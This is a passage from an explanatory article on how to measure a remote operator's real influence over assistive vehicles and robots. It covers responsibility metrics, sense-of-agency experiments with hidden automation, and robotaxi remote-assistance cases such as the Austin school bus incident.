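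In the constructed example, moving the operator's target by 10 centimetres changes where the vehicle stops by 2 centimetres when the operator's delay is 0.2 seconds, but by only 0.67 centimetres when the delay is 0.7 seconds. Replay would therefore detect a loss of influence that the assistance weight does not show.

Many outcomes are uncertain, so a replay may have to compare probabilities. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021), which deals with climate policy, defines a party's influence by the range of likelihoods that its strategies cover:

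influence = highest probability of the outcome − lowest probability of the outcome

If the chance of a collision is 60% with the operator's worst available input and 10% with the best, the operator's influence is 50 percentage points. If the machine will brake in time whatever the operator does, both probabilities are close to zero, and so is the influence.

Companies that test self-driving cars have used this kind of replay for years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what would probably have happened if a trained operator hadn't taken over. Each simulation starts from the recorded behaviour of the car and other road users and covers a few seconds. Waymo calls the results "informative, but not definitive", partly because simulated people don't behave exactly like real ones.

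A replay becomes less reliable as it gets longer. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) studies video models that show what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had braked earlier or accelerated. It keeps other road users' behaviour as recorded, and suggests that this works for about the first second after the change, because people take about that long to react. After that, a cyclist in the recording, for example, is reacting to something the car does not do in the replay. For a remotely driven car, that second should be counted from when the changed command reaches the wheels, not from when the operator gives it.

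A replay that changes the operator's steering has to run the assistant's software again rather than reuse the machine's recorded behaviour, because the assistant will respond differently to the new steering. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) offers a way to split the total effect of a changed action between the responses of the other parties and changes in the environment. Its example is an AI system and a clinician treating sepsis.

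Replay can fail completely when either party would have produced the result alone. Suppose the operator and the machine both brake for a pedestrian, and either would have stopped the car in time. Removing either one's command changes nothing, so neither appears to have helped prevent the collision. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes an earlier measure that handles this case. It gives each party a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's action makes a difference. Here each party's braking would matter if the other hadn't braked, so N is 1 and each gets one half.

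The replay can also give almost any answer, depending on which alternative input is chosen. An operator could nearly always have driven the car into a wall, so a replay that includes that option will show a lot of influence. Including a swerve around a cyclist who hadn't yet appeared on the operator's screen would be equally misleading. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that responsibility may also depend on what each agent was capable of. For a delayed operator, the fairest alternatives are probably those a competent person could have chosen from what was on the screen at the time.

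Two measures from 2025 are based on the options one party leaves another. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) compares the safe movements left to a pedestrian when a robot cuts in front with those available if the robot had behaved as expected. If the pedestrian's safe movements fall from 50 to 20, the robot's score is 0.6. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures the loss of empowerment, which is roughly a person's ability to reach different states of the world, and shows that helping one person can reduce a bystander's empowerment.

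One could count a delayed operator's remaining options in a similar way. The count would show what the operator could still do, but not whether the operator used any of those options.

### Douer and Meyer's responsibility measure

Douer and Meyer ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once an observer knows everything the machine sensed, concluded and chose. Their model attributes whatever remains to the human:

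responsibility = H(Z given the machine's variables) / H(Z)

Z is the action the system carries out. H is entropy, the same measure of spread that Genua and colleagues use for goals, but here in bits. When the machine makes a recommendation Y and the human's choice X decides the action, the formula becomes:

responsibility = H(X given Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

A later paper by the same authors misprints H(Y) as H(X) in the last expression. A result of 0 means the recommendation completely determines the choice, and 1 means the choice is independent of it.

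The operator at the 100 obstacles chooses left and right equally often, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the observer knows the recommendation, the only remaining uncertainty is whether this is one of the 5% of cases in which the operator departs from it:

H(X given Y) = −0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits

The responsibility is therefore 29%. This is higher than the 5% of cases the operator changes because the observer can't tell in advance which cases those will be. The figure also depends on how often the software recommends each side. If it recommends the left side in 90% of cases and the operator still departs from 5% of the recommendations for each side, the responsibility is 49%, because the operator's choices vary less overall and the same departures account for a larger share of the variation.

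To calculate the measure, an investigator needs enough cases to estimate how often each combination of recommendation and choice occurs. The behaviour of the person, the machine and the surroundings must also stay statistically stable. An operator who is learning or getting tired breaks this assumption, though Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the measure separately for shorter periods. The model also has no term for time or link delay, so delay can affect the result only through the operator's choices.

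Random choices can produce a misleadingly high score. An operator who flips a coin scores 100%, because the choices are independent of the recommendation. An operator who always chooses left gets no score, because the choice never varies and the formula divides zero by zero.

This measure also can't distinguish independent agreement from obedience. Suppose one operator studies every obstacle, ignores the recommendation and happens to agree with it 95 times out of 100. Another follows it without looking but presses the wrong button five times. If the recommendations are split equally between two options, both operators can score 29%. To tell them apart, an investigator has to change the recommendation and see whether the operator's choice changes with it.

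Douer and Meyer tested the model in two experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Students played a factory inspector who had to reject defective items, shown as rectangles that tended to be longer than the good ones. A red or green light showed how the machine classified each item. In the first experiment, 60 students worked with both a weak and a strong machine. The rectangles were hard to tell apart for half of the students and easier for the rest. Each student did 50 practice trials and 50 scored trials with each machine. In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard version with two strong machines, one of which flagged items far more readily.

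| Student's ability | Machine | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, flags too readily | 73% | 85% |

The predictions are for people who make the best possible use of the machine's opinion. They were fairly accurate except when weak students had a strong machine with a suitable threshold, and the same exception appeared in the second experiment. These students relied too much on their own judgement, which gave them a larger share of the decision and made it worse. In the first experiment, they distinguished good items from bad ones less well than the machine did alone, so they would have done better to copy its light every time.

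The machine that flagged too readily marked 80% of items as defective, and about half of those were sound. Students took over most of the decision even though the machine could tell defective items from sound ones better than they could. People may keep more influence over a capable machine if its designers value the outcomes differently than they do, because its recommendations are then less useful to the people using it.

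Students' ratings of their own contribution closely tracked their measured contribution. But a light always showed them the machine's recommendation, and operators whose commands are blended with a machine's usually can't see the machine's input separately. The students also all chose between two options with no link delay, so the percentages are weak evidence about continuous steering.

*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) extends the idea to conditions that change during an event. In its model, a change in a person's ability to detect something, caused by tiredness for example, can sharply alter that person's responsibility. Saad and Meyer call this sharp change a "Responsibility Cliff". A growing delay might have a similar effect if it makes the operator's picture less informative.

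A single accident doesn't provide enough cases to estimate entropy. For single accidents, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes comparing what the person believed with what they would have believed from the machine's information alone or from their own alone. If a driver's own view suggested a 20% chance that a lane was blocked, the machine's data suggested 90% and the driver settled on 85%, the driver's belief came mostly from the machine. Investigators rarely know a driver's beliefs this precisely.

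The same paper therefore adds a score for how reasonable the person's action was:

reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action)

An action that is 1 unit worse than the best one scores 37%. If the investigator expresses the same values in units a tenth as large, the same action is 10 units worse and scores almost zero. The score can rank actions, but the percentage means little unless the investigator can justify the units.

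### Settling the outcome without steering

Someone with no authority over the steering can still decide what happens. Suppose a self-driving car stops behind a bus during a 20-minute trip and sends a remote assistant a query about whether the bus is letting children off. The assistant answers "no" after five seconds, and the car drives past. A robotaxi in Austin sent a remote worker nearly the same query about a school bus.

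The assistant gave no steering commands and was active for 0.4% of the trip, so every measure based on the controller's log puts its share of influence at or near zero. However, when the trip is replayed with the assistant's answer changed to "yes", the car waits, so the assistant had nearly all of the influence over whether the car passed the bus.

But the assistant may have got the answer from the machine. If the car had labelled the bus as parked, and assistants almost always accept its labels, the information-based measure would give the assistant a low share even though the car acted on the answer. In Douer and Meyer's main example, a weapon system classifies objects as targets, and an operator always makes the final decision to engage or abort. The operator's responsibility still falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator at distinguishing targets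 and its settings reflect the same values for the outcomes as the operator's.

In the same example, a human in the loop who must approve an engagement gets the same value as a human on the loop who can only stop it, because the measure leaves out time. On a delayed or broken link the difference could be decisive, because if no answer arrives, the system that needs approval waits and the other goes ahead.

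### A measurement protocol

None of the five measures is enough alone, but recording both commands and replaying the cases where they differ can measure the operator's share of the outcome reasonably well.

The record should contain the operator's command, the machine's command and the command the system executed, all with synchronized timestamps. The machine should calculate its own command even while the operator has full control, so that the two can be compared. The record should also include the assistance weight, the delay in each direction, and the image on the operator's screen when they gave each command. For a remote assistant, it should include the question, any answer the machine suggested, and how long the person took to respond.

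The investigator then looks for moments when the two commands differ by more than a preset limit, and replays each one twice, once with only the operator's command and once with only the machine's. If the two replays end differently, the investigator can check which one the real outcome resembled. Further replays should vary the operator's input within the range of what a competent person could have done with the same picture. The investigator has to name the outcome beforehand, such as which object the gripper picked up or how close the car came to a cyclist. Otherwise it is easy to pick the outcome that makes the operator look most or least important.

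Cases in which the operator and the machine agree also need checking, because the operator may just be following the machine. In a simulator, researchers can change the machine's suggestion and see whether the operator still makes the same choice. They can also plant errors, as in George and colleagues' simulator study, where the automation steered towards a motorcycle at some point in every assisted run and the driver had to prevent the crash. Tests like these would be dangerous on a public road.

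Planted errors also increase the sample size. If an operator and a machine agree in 95% of 1,000 decisions, there are only 50 disagreements to replay. Dividing them among four delays and four types of decision leaves about three in each group. Even if a group had 20 replays and the operator made no difference in any of them, that result would be consistent with the operator making a difference in up to about 14% of such cases.

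Studies should report the results separately for each delay and type of decision, with the number of cases in each group. Suppose the operator prevails in 180 of 200 disagreements about the route (90%) but in only 80 of 800 about steering (10%). The combined share of 26% obscures this difference.

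## Why operators may not notice that the machine has taken over

Asking operators whether they were in control is quicker than replaying disagreements, which requires a full log and a good simulator, but their answers may be wrong. In an experiment with a delayed control, almost nobody noticed that the machine was ignoring some of their commands, and people felt more in control when it ignored them.

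### Ignored commands that made people feel more in control

In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students steered a moving dot into a square in one corner of a screen. Each tap of the left or right key turned the dot's path by 10 degrees, and holding a key down turned it continuously. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. After every trial, the students rated their control over the dot from 1 to 9.

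In half of the 60 trials, the software carried out every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square's direction, the software ignored key presses that would have turned the dot further away. The researchers didn't tell participants about this help, only that the dot might sometimes be "delayed or out of their control".

| Delay | Key presses ignored in assisted trials | Effect of assistance on time taken | Effect of assistance on felt control |
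|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Faster | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Faster | Higher |

At the longest delay, half of the students' key presses did nothing, yet the students felt more in control than when the software carried out every key press. When the researchers asked afterwards about ignored commands, only one student had noticed that many failed while the dot was heading towards the square.

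The dot's turning speed helps to explain why students may not notice the help. Holding a key turns the dot at 190 degrees per second at first, and faster after a second. A student who lets go on seeing the dot point at the square has already commanded more turning that isn't visible yet. The excess is at least 19 degrees with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 76 degrees with 400 and 133 degrees with 700. Without help, the dot swings past the square. When the software drops the end of the command, the dot stays on course, so the student has little reason to suspect that the software intervened.

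### Judging control by success

In the comparator model, a common explanation of the sense of agency, the brain predicts what an action will cause and compares that prediction with what the person then perceives. If they match, the person feels that they caused the event. On this model alone, the students should have felt less in control when their commands were ignored.

Wen and colleagues think that the delay made the comparison unreliable. At 100 milliseconds, a student who taps the right key twice can look for a 20-degree turn. At 700 milliseconds, the student may have tapped several more times before that turn appears, so it is hard to tell which taps caused it. The students then seem to have assumed, more simply, that if the dot reached the square quickly, they must have been steering it well.

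This fits cue integration theory, which holds that people combine evidence from their own movements with external evidence, such as the result of an action, and give more weight to whichever seems more reliable. A related account distinguishes an immediate feeling of agency from a later judgement of it. A rating given after the trial mainly reflects the judgement, which can draw on anything the person knows by then.

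The statistical support for this explanation is weaker than it looks. In the researchers' analysis, assistance affected the ratings only through better performance. They report that their simplified model fitted the data perfectly, but it had so many paths that it would have fitted any results from this design. They also didn't ask students why they had felt more in control. Better performance can't be the whole explanation, because students performed about as well with help at a 400-millisecond delay as without help at 100 milliseconds, but felt less in control at the longer delay.

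Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, tested the role of success more directly. Twenty-two people steered a similar dot with a delay of 250 or 750 milliseconds, and the software carried out every command. The target switched between white and blue at random intervals, and a trial succeeded only if the dot arrived while the target was white. On average, each person succeeded about 50 times and failed about 48 times by arriving on blue, with no measurable difference in the time taken or the number of key presses. People still said they had been more in control of the dot when they succeeded, so a chance outcome changed how they judged steering they had already finished.

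### Why help sometimes lowers the feeling of control

In other experiments, more help made people feel less in control, or made no difference until the machine was doing nearly everything. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, increased hidden help in steps. Sixty people, 30 in each of two experiments, used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. At an automation level L, the software removed that fraction of the error:

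cursor position = L × (centre of the bar) + (1 − L) × (position set by the joystick)

This is the same blending formula, with L as the assistance weight. At L = 0.9, a joystick movement that would normally shift the cursor by 100 pixels shifts it by 10.

People felt slightly more in control at 33% automation than under manual control. Their ratings didn't differ significantly from manual control at 66%, 80%, 85% or 90%, and were lower at 95% and under full automation. The paper's summary describes a sense of agency that increased with automation and began to decline above 90%, but the only clear increase over manual control was the small one at 33%. People rated their own performance far higher than under manual control at every level of automation, even when the joystick did nothing.

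Collier and colleagues found that as the machine's weight rose from 0 to 1, a real robot arm took shorter paths to the objects, but people felt less in control. When two trials differed by only 0.1 in the machine's weight, most people said the help had been equal. They were more accurate when the difference was 0.2 or more. A weight that rose in small steps during a task might therefore go unnoticed, although the experiment compared only separate trials.

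In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues automated whole steps of a task. Thirteen people supervised a simulated aircraft and had to avoid other planes. With the least automation, they chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. The researchers first automated the choice, then the choice and the setting, and finally all three steps. Participants' ratings of their causal involvement fell with each increase in automation.

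The same people also estimated the time between the button press and a message about the result. This method relies on intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer in time than they are. The estimates grew longer with each automated step, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. The effect appeared when the true interval was 1.5 or 2.25 seconds but not when it was 0.75 seconds.

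| Task | Were people aware of the help? | Delay | Felt control as help increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a dot | Not told, and almost nobody noticed the pattern | 0.1 to 0.7 s | Rose at the longer delays |
| Keeping a cursor on a bar | Not told | None added | Rose at 33%, close to manual up to 90%, then fell |
| Guiding a robot arm | Told, with practice | None added | Fell |
| Avoiding another aircraft | Could see which steps were automatic | 0.75 to 2.25 s until the result | Fell |

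Not being told about the computer's help can't be the only reason people feel more in control with it. Oishi and colleagues describe an experiment by Inoue and others that repeated the dot task and announced before each trial whether the computer would help. People still felt more in control with help.

It may matter more whether people can perceive the machine's action as it happens. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) reviews a simulator study in which the system steered only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers felt less in control than when they drove without assistance, probably because they could easily detect the intervention.

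Continuous action makes the machine's part harder to perceive. People in the aircraft task knew which steps they hadn't done, but people using a joystick keep moving their hand and can't easily separate its effect from the software's. Ueda and colleagues made this harder still by hiding the cursor for the first five seconds, so that nobody saw it start by itself, and again whenever a person stopped moving it for more than a second. Operators of ordinary equipment might therefore notice heavy automation sooner than people did in that experiment.

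It also matters how hard the task is without help. A dot that responds 700 milliseconds late is hard to steer, so help brings an obvious improvement. The robot arm responded at once, so people could see when it moved differently from the joystick, and a slightly straighter path may have meant little to them. The 2019 review also describes a remotely operated construction machine whose software mixed an ideal path with the operator's own. Performance improved and operators felt almost as much in control as when they steered manually, but their sense of control dropped sharply when the software drove towards the goal instead.

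The choice of measure doesn't explain the contrast between the dot and the aircraft, because the ratings and time estimates agreed in the aircraft task. But the two measures can differ. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes two experiments in which people gave a computer an instruction, the computer acted on it, and the action had a further result. Time estimates showed a sense of agency over the computer's action but not over the final result. Yet people judged that they had caused the result if their instruction was specific and the result was meaningful.

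In supervisory control, a remote assistant who answers a self-driving car's question may largely decide what the car does next, yet have no immediate feeling of having done it. Didion and colleagues recommend systems that prompt people to reflect on their responsibility, since the immediate feeling may not prompt that reflection.

### Were the participants right?

Perhaps the students who steered the dot were right to report that they had more control with help. They wanted the dot in the square, and with help it got there faster. They would probably have held back many of the ignored key presses if they had seen where the dot was pointing at that moment, so ignoring those presses served their purpose. If control means getting a machine to do what one intends, the students did have more of it with help.

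This reply is partly convincing, but it doesn't fit the results of the experiment with the changing target colour. Success there was mostly luck, and participants steered no better in the trials that succeeded, yet they rated their control higher in those trials.

The reply also depends on the person and the machine having the same goal. The researchers gave every student the same task, and the software had the target square's location. If a student had wanted to send the dot to another corner, the software would have ignored every turn away from the square once the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the square's direction. The student would have had very little influence over where the dot ended up. Students had just as little influence in the assisted trials they rated highly, but they had no reason to find out, because they never wanted the dot to go anywhere else. The experiment therefore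 couldn't test what people feel when their goal conflicts with the machine's.

Some evidence suggests that people notice an open conflict. Before *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025), the same team studied a telepresence robot that overrode its user's steering as soon as the user stopped giving input. Users said they felt they were "fighting against the robot". The 2019 review describes similar results for pairs of people. Partners who had the same intention both felt a strong sense of agency, but when their intentions conflicted, only the one who made the decision did.

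A small conflict between the operator and the software is easier to miss than a large one. A remote driver might want to leave more room beside a parked van than the software does, but because the video is delayed, the driver would see the difference only after the car had begun to pass. A driver who has agreed with the software for years also has little evidence of what will happen the first time they disagree. Until then, being able to overrule the software might feel exactly the same as being unable to.

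### Why operators' reports can't prove control

An operator's statement that they were in control is weak evidence that they were. With hidden help at 90%, the joystick had a tenth of its normal effect on the cursor, but the average rating of control didn't differ significantly from the rating under manual control.

Reports of losing control deserve more attention, but they can also be wrong. When students steered the dot without help and with a 700-millisecond delay, the software carried out every command, but they felt less in control than when it ignored half their commands. According to the 2019 review, people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they feel much the same in all of them.

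Recent experiments with remote robots also suggest that operators may not notice when the machine takes over, though none of those described here combined a real delayed link, hidden help and ratings of felt control. In a study by Genua and colleagues, users felt about as much in control as they did with an older method that gave the machine much less weight, but the test added no link delay and wasn't designed to hide the help.

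Kalliokoski and colleagues added a one-second delay to the controls of a simulated telepresence robot and compared two ways of dividing the work, with 20 people in each of two experiments. In one, people could take over the steering completely, while in the other, the robot always steered and people could only shift its planned route and change its speed. The workload people reported didn't differ significantly between the two, despite the large difference in who steered.

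The interface can also change how much agency operators feel. *MESSPa* is a shoulder pad for controlling a robotic arm, which can be worn or detached. In *MESSPa* (2026), people using the detached arm reported significantly more agency with the pad than with a keyboard. They also worked faster with the pad, so some of the added sense of agency may reflect better control. Agency ratings from different control stations are therefore hard to compare.

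A mistaken feeling of control could affect what operators do. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) had people inflate simulated balloons for money, which they could lose if a balloon burst. Among the balloons that didn't burst, people stopped after an average of 17.0 pumps when they pumped by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped for them. In further experiments, lower automation and higher reliability both went with a stronger sense of agency and more risk-taking. If hidden help also makes remote drivers feel more in control, they might take more risks, but a balloon game can't show whether they would.

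### Announcing help and timing it

A general warning that the machine may step in does little to help people recognize when it has. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* (Nakashima and Kumada, 2022), 24 people tried to stop a sliding circle near a goal by pressing a key. In 86% of trials, the software stopped the circle regardless of the key press. The researchers had told everyone that such trials would occur, but not which ones. People still rated their control over these stops at between 5.5 and 6.1 out of 10, compared with about 6.8 when their key press actually controlled the stop.

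In some of the automatic trials, the circle flashed when people pressed the key, and their average rating of control rose from 5.8 to 6.1. Flashes at random moments lowered the rating. A predictive display also responds at once when the driver turns the wheel, so it might strengthen the feeling of control in the same way, even if software later changes the steering.

Specific announcements seem more useful. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, Le Goff, Rey and colleagues told people supervising an aircraft what the system would do next. These messages improved both performance and acceptance of the system. In Douer and Meyer's factory task, a light showed the machine's assessment, which may also be why people there judged their own contribution fairly accurately.

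But an announcement doesn't make felt control a reliable measure, as Inoue's result shows. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people saw a hint about what to do, too brief to notice, before pressing a key. When the hint matched the key, they felt more in control but didn't respond faster.

On a delayed link, a message may also come too late. If a message takes 0.2 seconds to reach the driver and the car brakes 0.1 seconds after sending it, the braking starts before the message arrives. The driver can still learn the rules for such interventions before the trip and see a record of each one afterwards. Guidance through the hand controller can make it easier to feel what the machine is doing, though delay affects this too.

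Designers can also choose when help begins. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025) studied this in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, using a simulated gripper that 20 people operated through a shoulder harness. When an object began to slip, the operators had to tighten the grip, and the robot helped after a delay of 0 to 600 milliseconds. The operators' own median reaction time was 380 milliseconds.

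When the robot helped immediately, it reduced the slip by 25 centimetres on average, but people felt much less in control. They felt less in control with any help than without it, probably because they could feel the robot's action through the harness. When the robot did help, they felt most in control if it waited 400 or 500 milliseconds, close to their own reaction time. At 500 milliseconds, though, the help reduced the slip by only 2.5 centimetres.

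A remote operator watching a screen might not have that clue. Suppose the link adds a half-second round-trip delay, and the robot tightens its grip 380 milliseconds after the slip begins. The video delays the slip and the robot's response equally, so the operator sees the grip tighten 380 milliseconds after seeing the slip, just as they react. The tightening would look like an instant response to their command, even though that command could have no visible effect for another half second. Davis and colleagues did not test such a link, but this timing could make it very hard for operators to tell the machine's help from their own action.

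If operators need to know who is in control, displaying their commands beside the machine's actions would probably help more than careful timing. In the dot experiment, this would have shown students that up to half of their key presses had no effect. They might have felt less in control, but they would have known that the software determined which turns took effect.

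## Testing whether a person can correct the machine in time: robotaxis

An operator who notices that software has taken over still needs enough time to do something about it. The veto window starts when a danger becomes visible and ends at the last moment when an operator's correction could still prevent harm. A person can correct the machine only if

picture delay + time to notice and decide + command delay + actuation < veto window

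Actuation is the time the brakes or steering take to respond.

### Working out the sum for a car at 36 km/h

If a pedestrian steps out at distance D from a car with speed v and braking distance B, then

veto window = (D − B) / v

At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. To avoid hitting a pedestrian, it must therefore start braking within one second if the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, or within three seconds if the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead.

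The robotaxi company Motional reported that information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from its cars to its remote staff and 80 milliseconds back, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Motional's actuation time isn't public, so the table uses the 270 milliseconds that Provost and colleagues calculated for their car in Luxembourg. These delays total 0.65 seconds, not counting the time the person takes to respond.

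| Human response | Total time | Distance at which the pedestrian must step out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s, Sheridan's minimum | 0.85 s | 18.5 m |
| 0.38 s, the median in the slipping-gripper experiment | 1.03 s | 20.3 m |
| 1 s, assumed for drivers in the earlier examples | 1.65 s | 26.5 m |
| 3 s for the whole exchange, link included | 3.27 s | 42.7 m |

The last row is probably the most realistic for robotaxi staff. Waymo, the largest US operator, says its cars wait "a matter of seconds" on average between sending a question and receiving the answer. It gives no exact number, so three seconds is only an example. A link as fast as Motional's would account for less than an eighth of the total in that row, so a better network would hardly change the result.

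The calculation also assumes that somebody is watching when the pedestrian steps out. Waymo's staff respond when the software sends a request and don't monitor the cars continuously, so they may never see a danger that the software doesn't recognize.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how little a remote person can do in such a case. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but still hit a child near a school. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to move to the kerb. Waymo says it doesn't design requests for remote assistance for avoiding collisions in real time.

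### Advising a car and driving one

Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its staff give advice, which the car's software can use or reject. This is remote assistance rather than remote driving.

Companies differ in what they count as advice. Markey's office collected their letters in a file that opens with the reply from Aurora, a self-driving truck company (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's staff have tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. May Mobility's staff can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour. Motional's cars usually stop or slow down before they request help, then propose a plan that a person can approve or replace. Motional's staff may also direct a car to stop safely in unusual conditions, such as an emergency scene.

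Tesla goes further and lets its staff drive the cars remotely. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, take direct control. According to Tesla's letter, they can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The software has to grant them access, and it checks the quality of the connection first.

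The speed cap makes the veto test much easier to pass. At 10 mph (16 km/h), a car that brakes at the same rate as before stops in 2 metres. With Motional's delays and a one-second human response, the operator needs to see an obstacle about 9 metres away, compared with 26.5 metres at 36 km/h. Tesla hasn't published its own latency, so the distance for its cars could be shorter or longer.

Tesla's remote drivers have still crashed cars. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes that Tesla reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In July 2025, a remote driver in Austin, Texas, drove over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May 2026, a remote driver in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at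 2 mph while trying to get a car out of a dead-end road.

Delay doesn't obviously explain these crashes. The fence, the barricade and the stump all stood still, so the remote drivers could have looked for as long as they liked before moving. A poor view or a misjudgement could explain the crashes equally well. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that a safety monitor was behind the wheel in the first two. The monitor had no link delay but didn't prevent either crash.

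Tesla's crash reports can't show how often remote driving fails, because they cover only incidents that ended in a crash. Electrek points out that all three remote interventions in those reports ended in a collision, but Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff drive remotely, so these could be three crashes in ten attempts or in ten thousand.

Waymo has one tool that resembles remote driving. A specially trained agent can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. At that speed, a car travels only about 27 centimetres during a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds. In February 2026, Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

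### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, Senator Markey sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published its report in March. The latencies in the table are one-way. The last column is based on the assumption that latency is the same in both directions, unless the company gave separate figures.

| Company | Usual latency (ms) | Worst case (ms) | Distance travelled during a usual round trip at 10 m/s |
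|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 | 2.0–2.8 m |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | Not reported | 3.0 m |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported | 4.0 m |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 | Not reported | 5.0 m |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back | Not reported | 3.8 m |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 | – |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not reported | Not reported | – |

Motional gives the highest figure for usual one-way delay, but its round-trip delay appears to be shorter than Nuro's and shorter than Waymo's to the Philippines. If May Mobility's worst-case delay applied in both directions, a car would travel 10 metres during the round trip.

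The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compares these figures with the 300-millisecond limit from studies of remote driving, but concedes that no research has set a limit for remote assistance. The comparison is not very informative because a remote driver has to correct the steering continuously, while a remote assistant may take several seconds to answer one question about a stopped car.

Markey had asked in his letter for a more useful figure, the time between a car's request and a person beginning to deal with it. Waymo answered with the transmission time, which it explained excludes the time needed to assign a request to an agent and for the agent to review and answer it. It gave neither an exact average nor a worst case for the whole exchange, and the veto test depends mostly on those figures.

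None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret, and May Mobility added that different companies' numbers wouldn't be comparable. Motional gave only a proportion, saying that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%. This change alone doesn't establish whether the total rose or fell. For every 100 interactions in 2022, there would now be about 11 if the number involving other causes stayed constant, but 1,500 if the number involving obstacles did. A fall is much more likely, because Motional says its cars have become better at avoiding obstacles.

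A count of requests would also overstate the staff's influence. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before a person answers. A better measure is how often a person's answer changes what the car does, which Markey had also asked for.

According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and said he was working on legislation. No such bill seems to have followed by early December 2026. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how self-driving vehicles behave on the road.

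### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case where a remote person's answer seems to have mattered a great deal. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop and wait.

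An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

The software determined when to send the agent a question and what the question covered. It covered only the bus and its signals, not whether children were crossing or whether the car should go. The agent answered with one word, but the car waited for that answer before leaving, so the answer apparently let it proceed.

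The NTSB calls its account preliminary and hasn't determined a cause. To confirm that the answer let the car proceed, investigators would need to replay the event with the answer changed to "Yes" or left out, and they would need a record of what the agent saw. Waymo says it logs every interaction between its staff and its cars, so some of this evidence probably exists.

The NTSB has not blamed latency in anything it has published about the case. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture and whether the agent had a US driving licence. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo's typical one-way latency to its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and even a picture several seconds old would probably have shown the lights and stop arms. The office's concern about licences applies to staff in the Philippines, but this agent was in Michigan.

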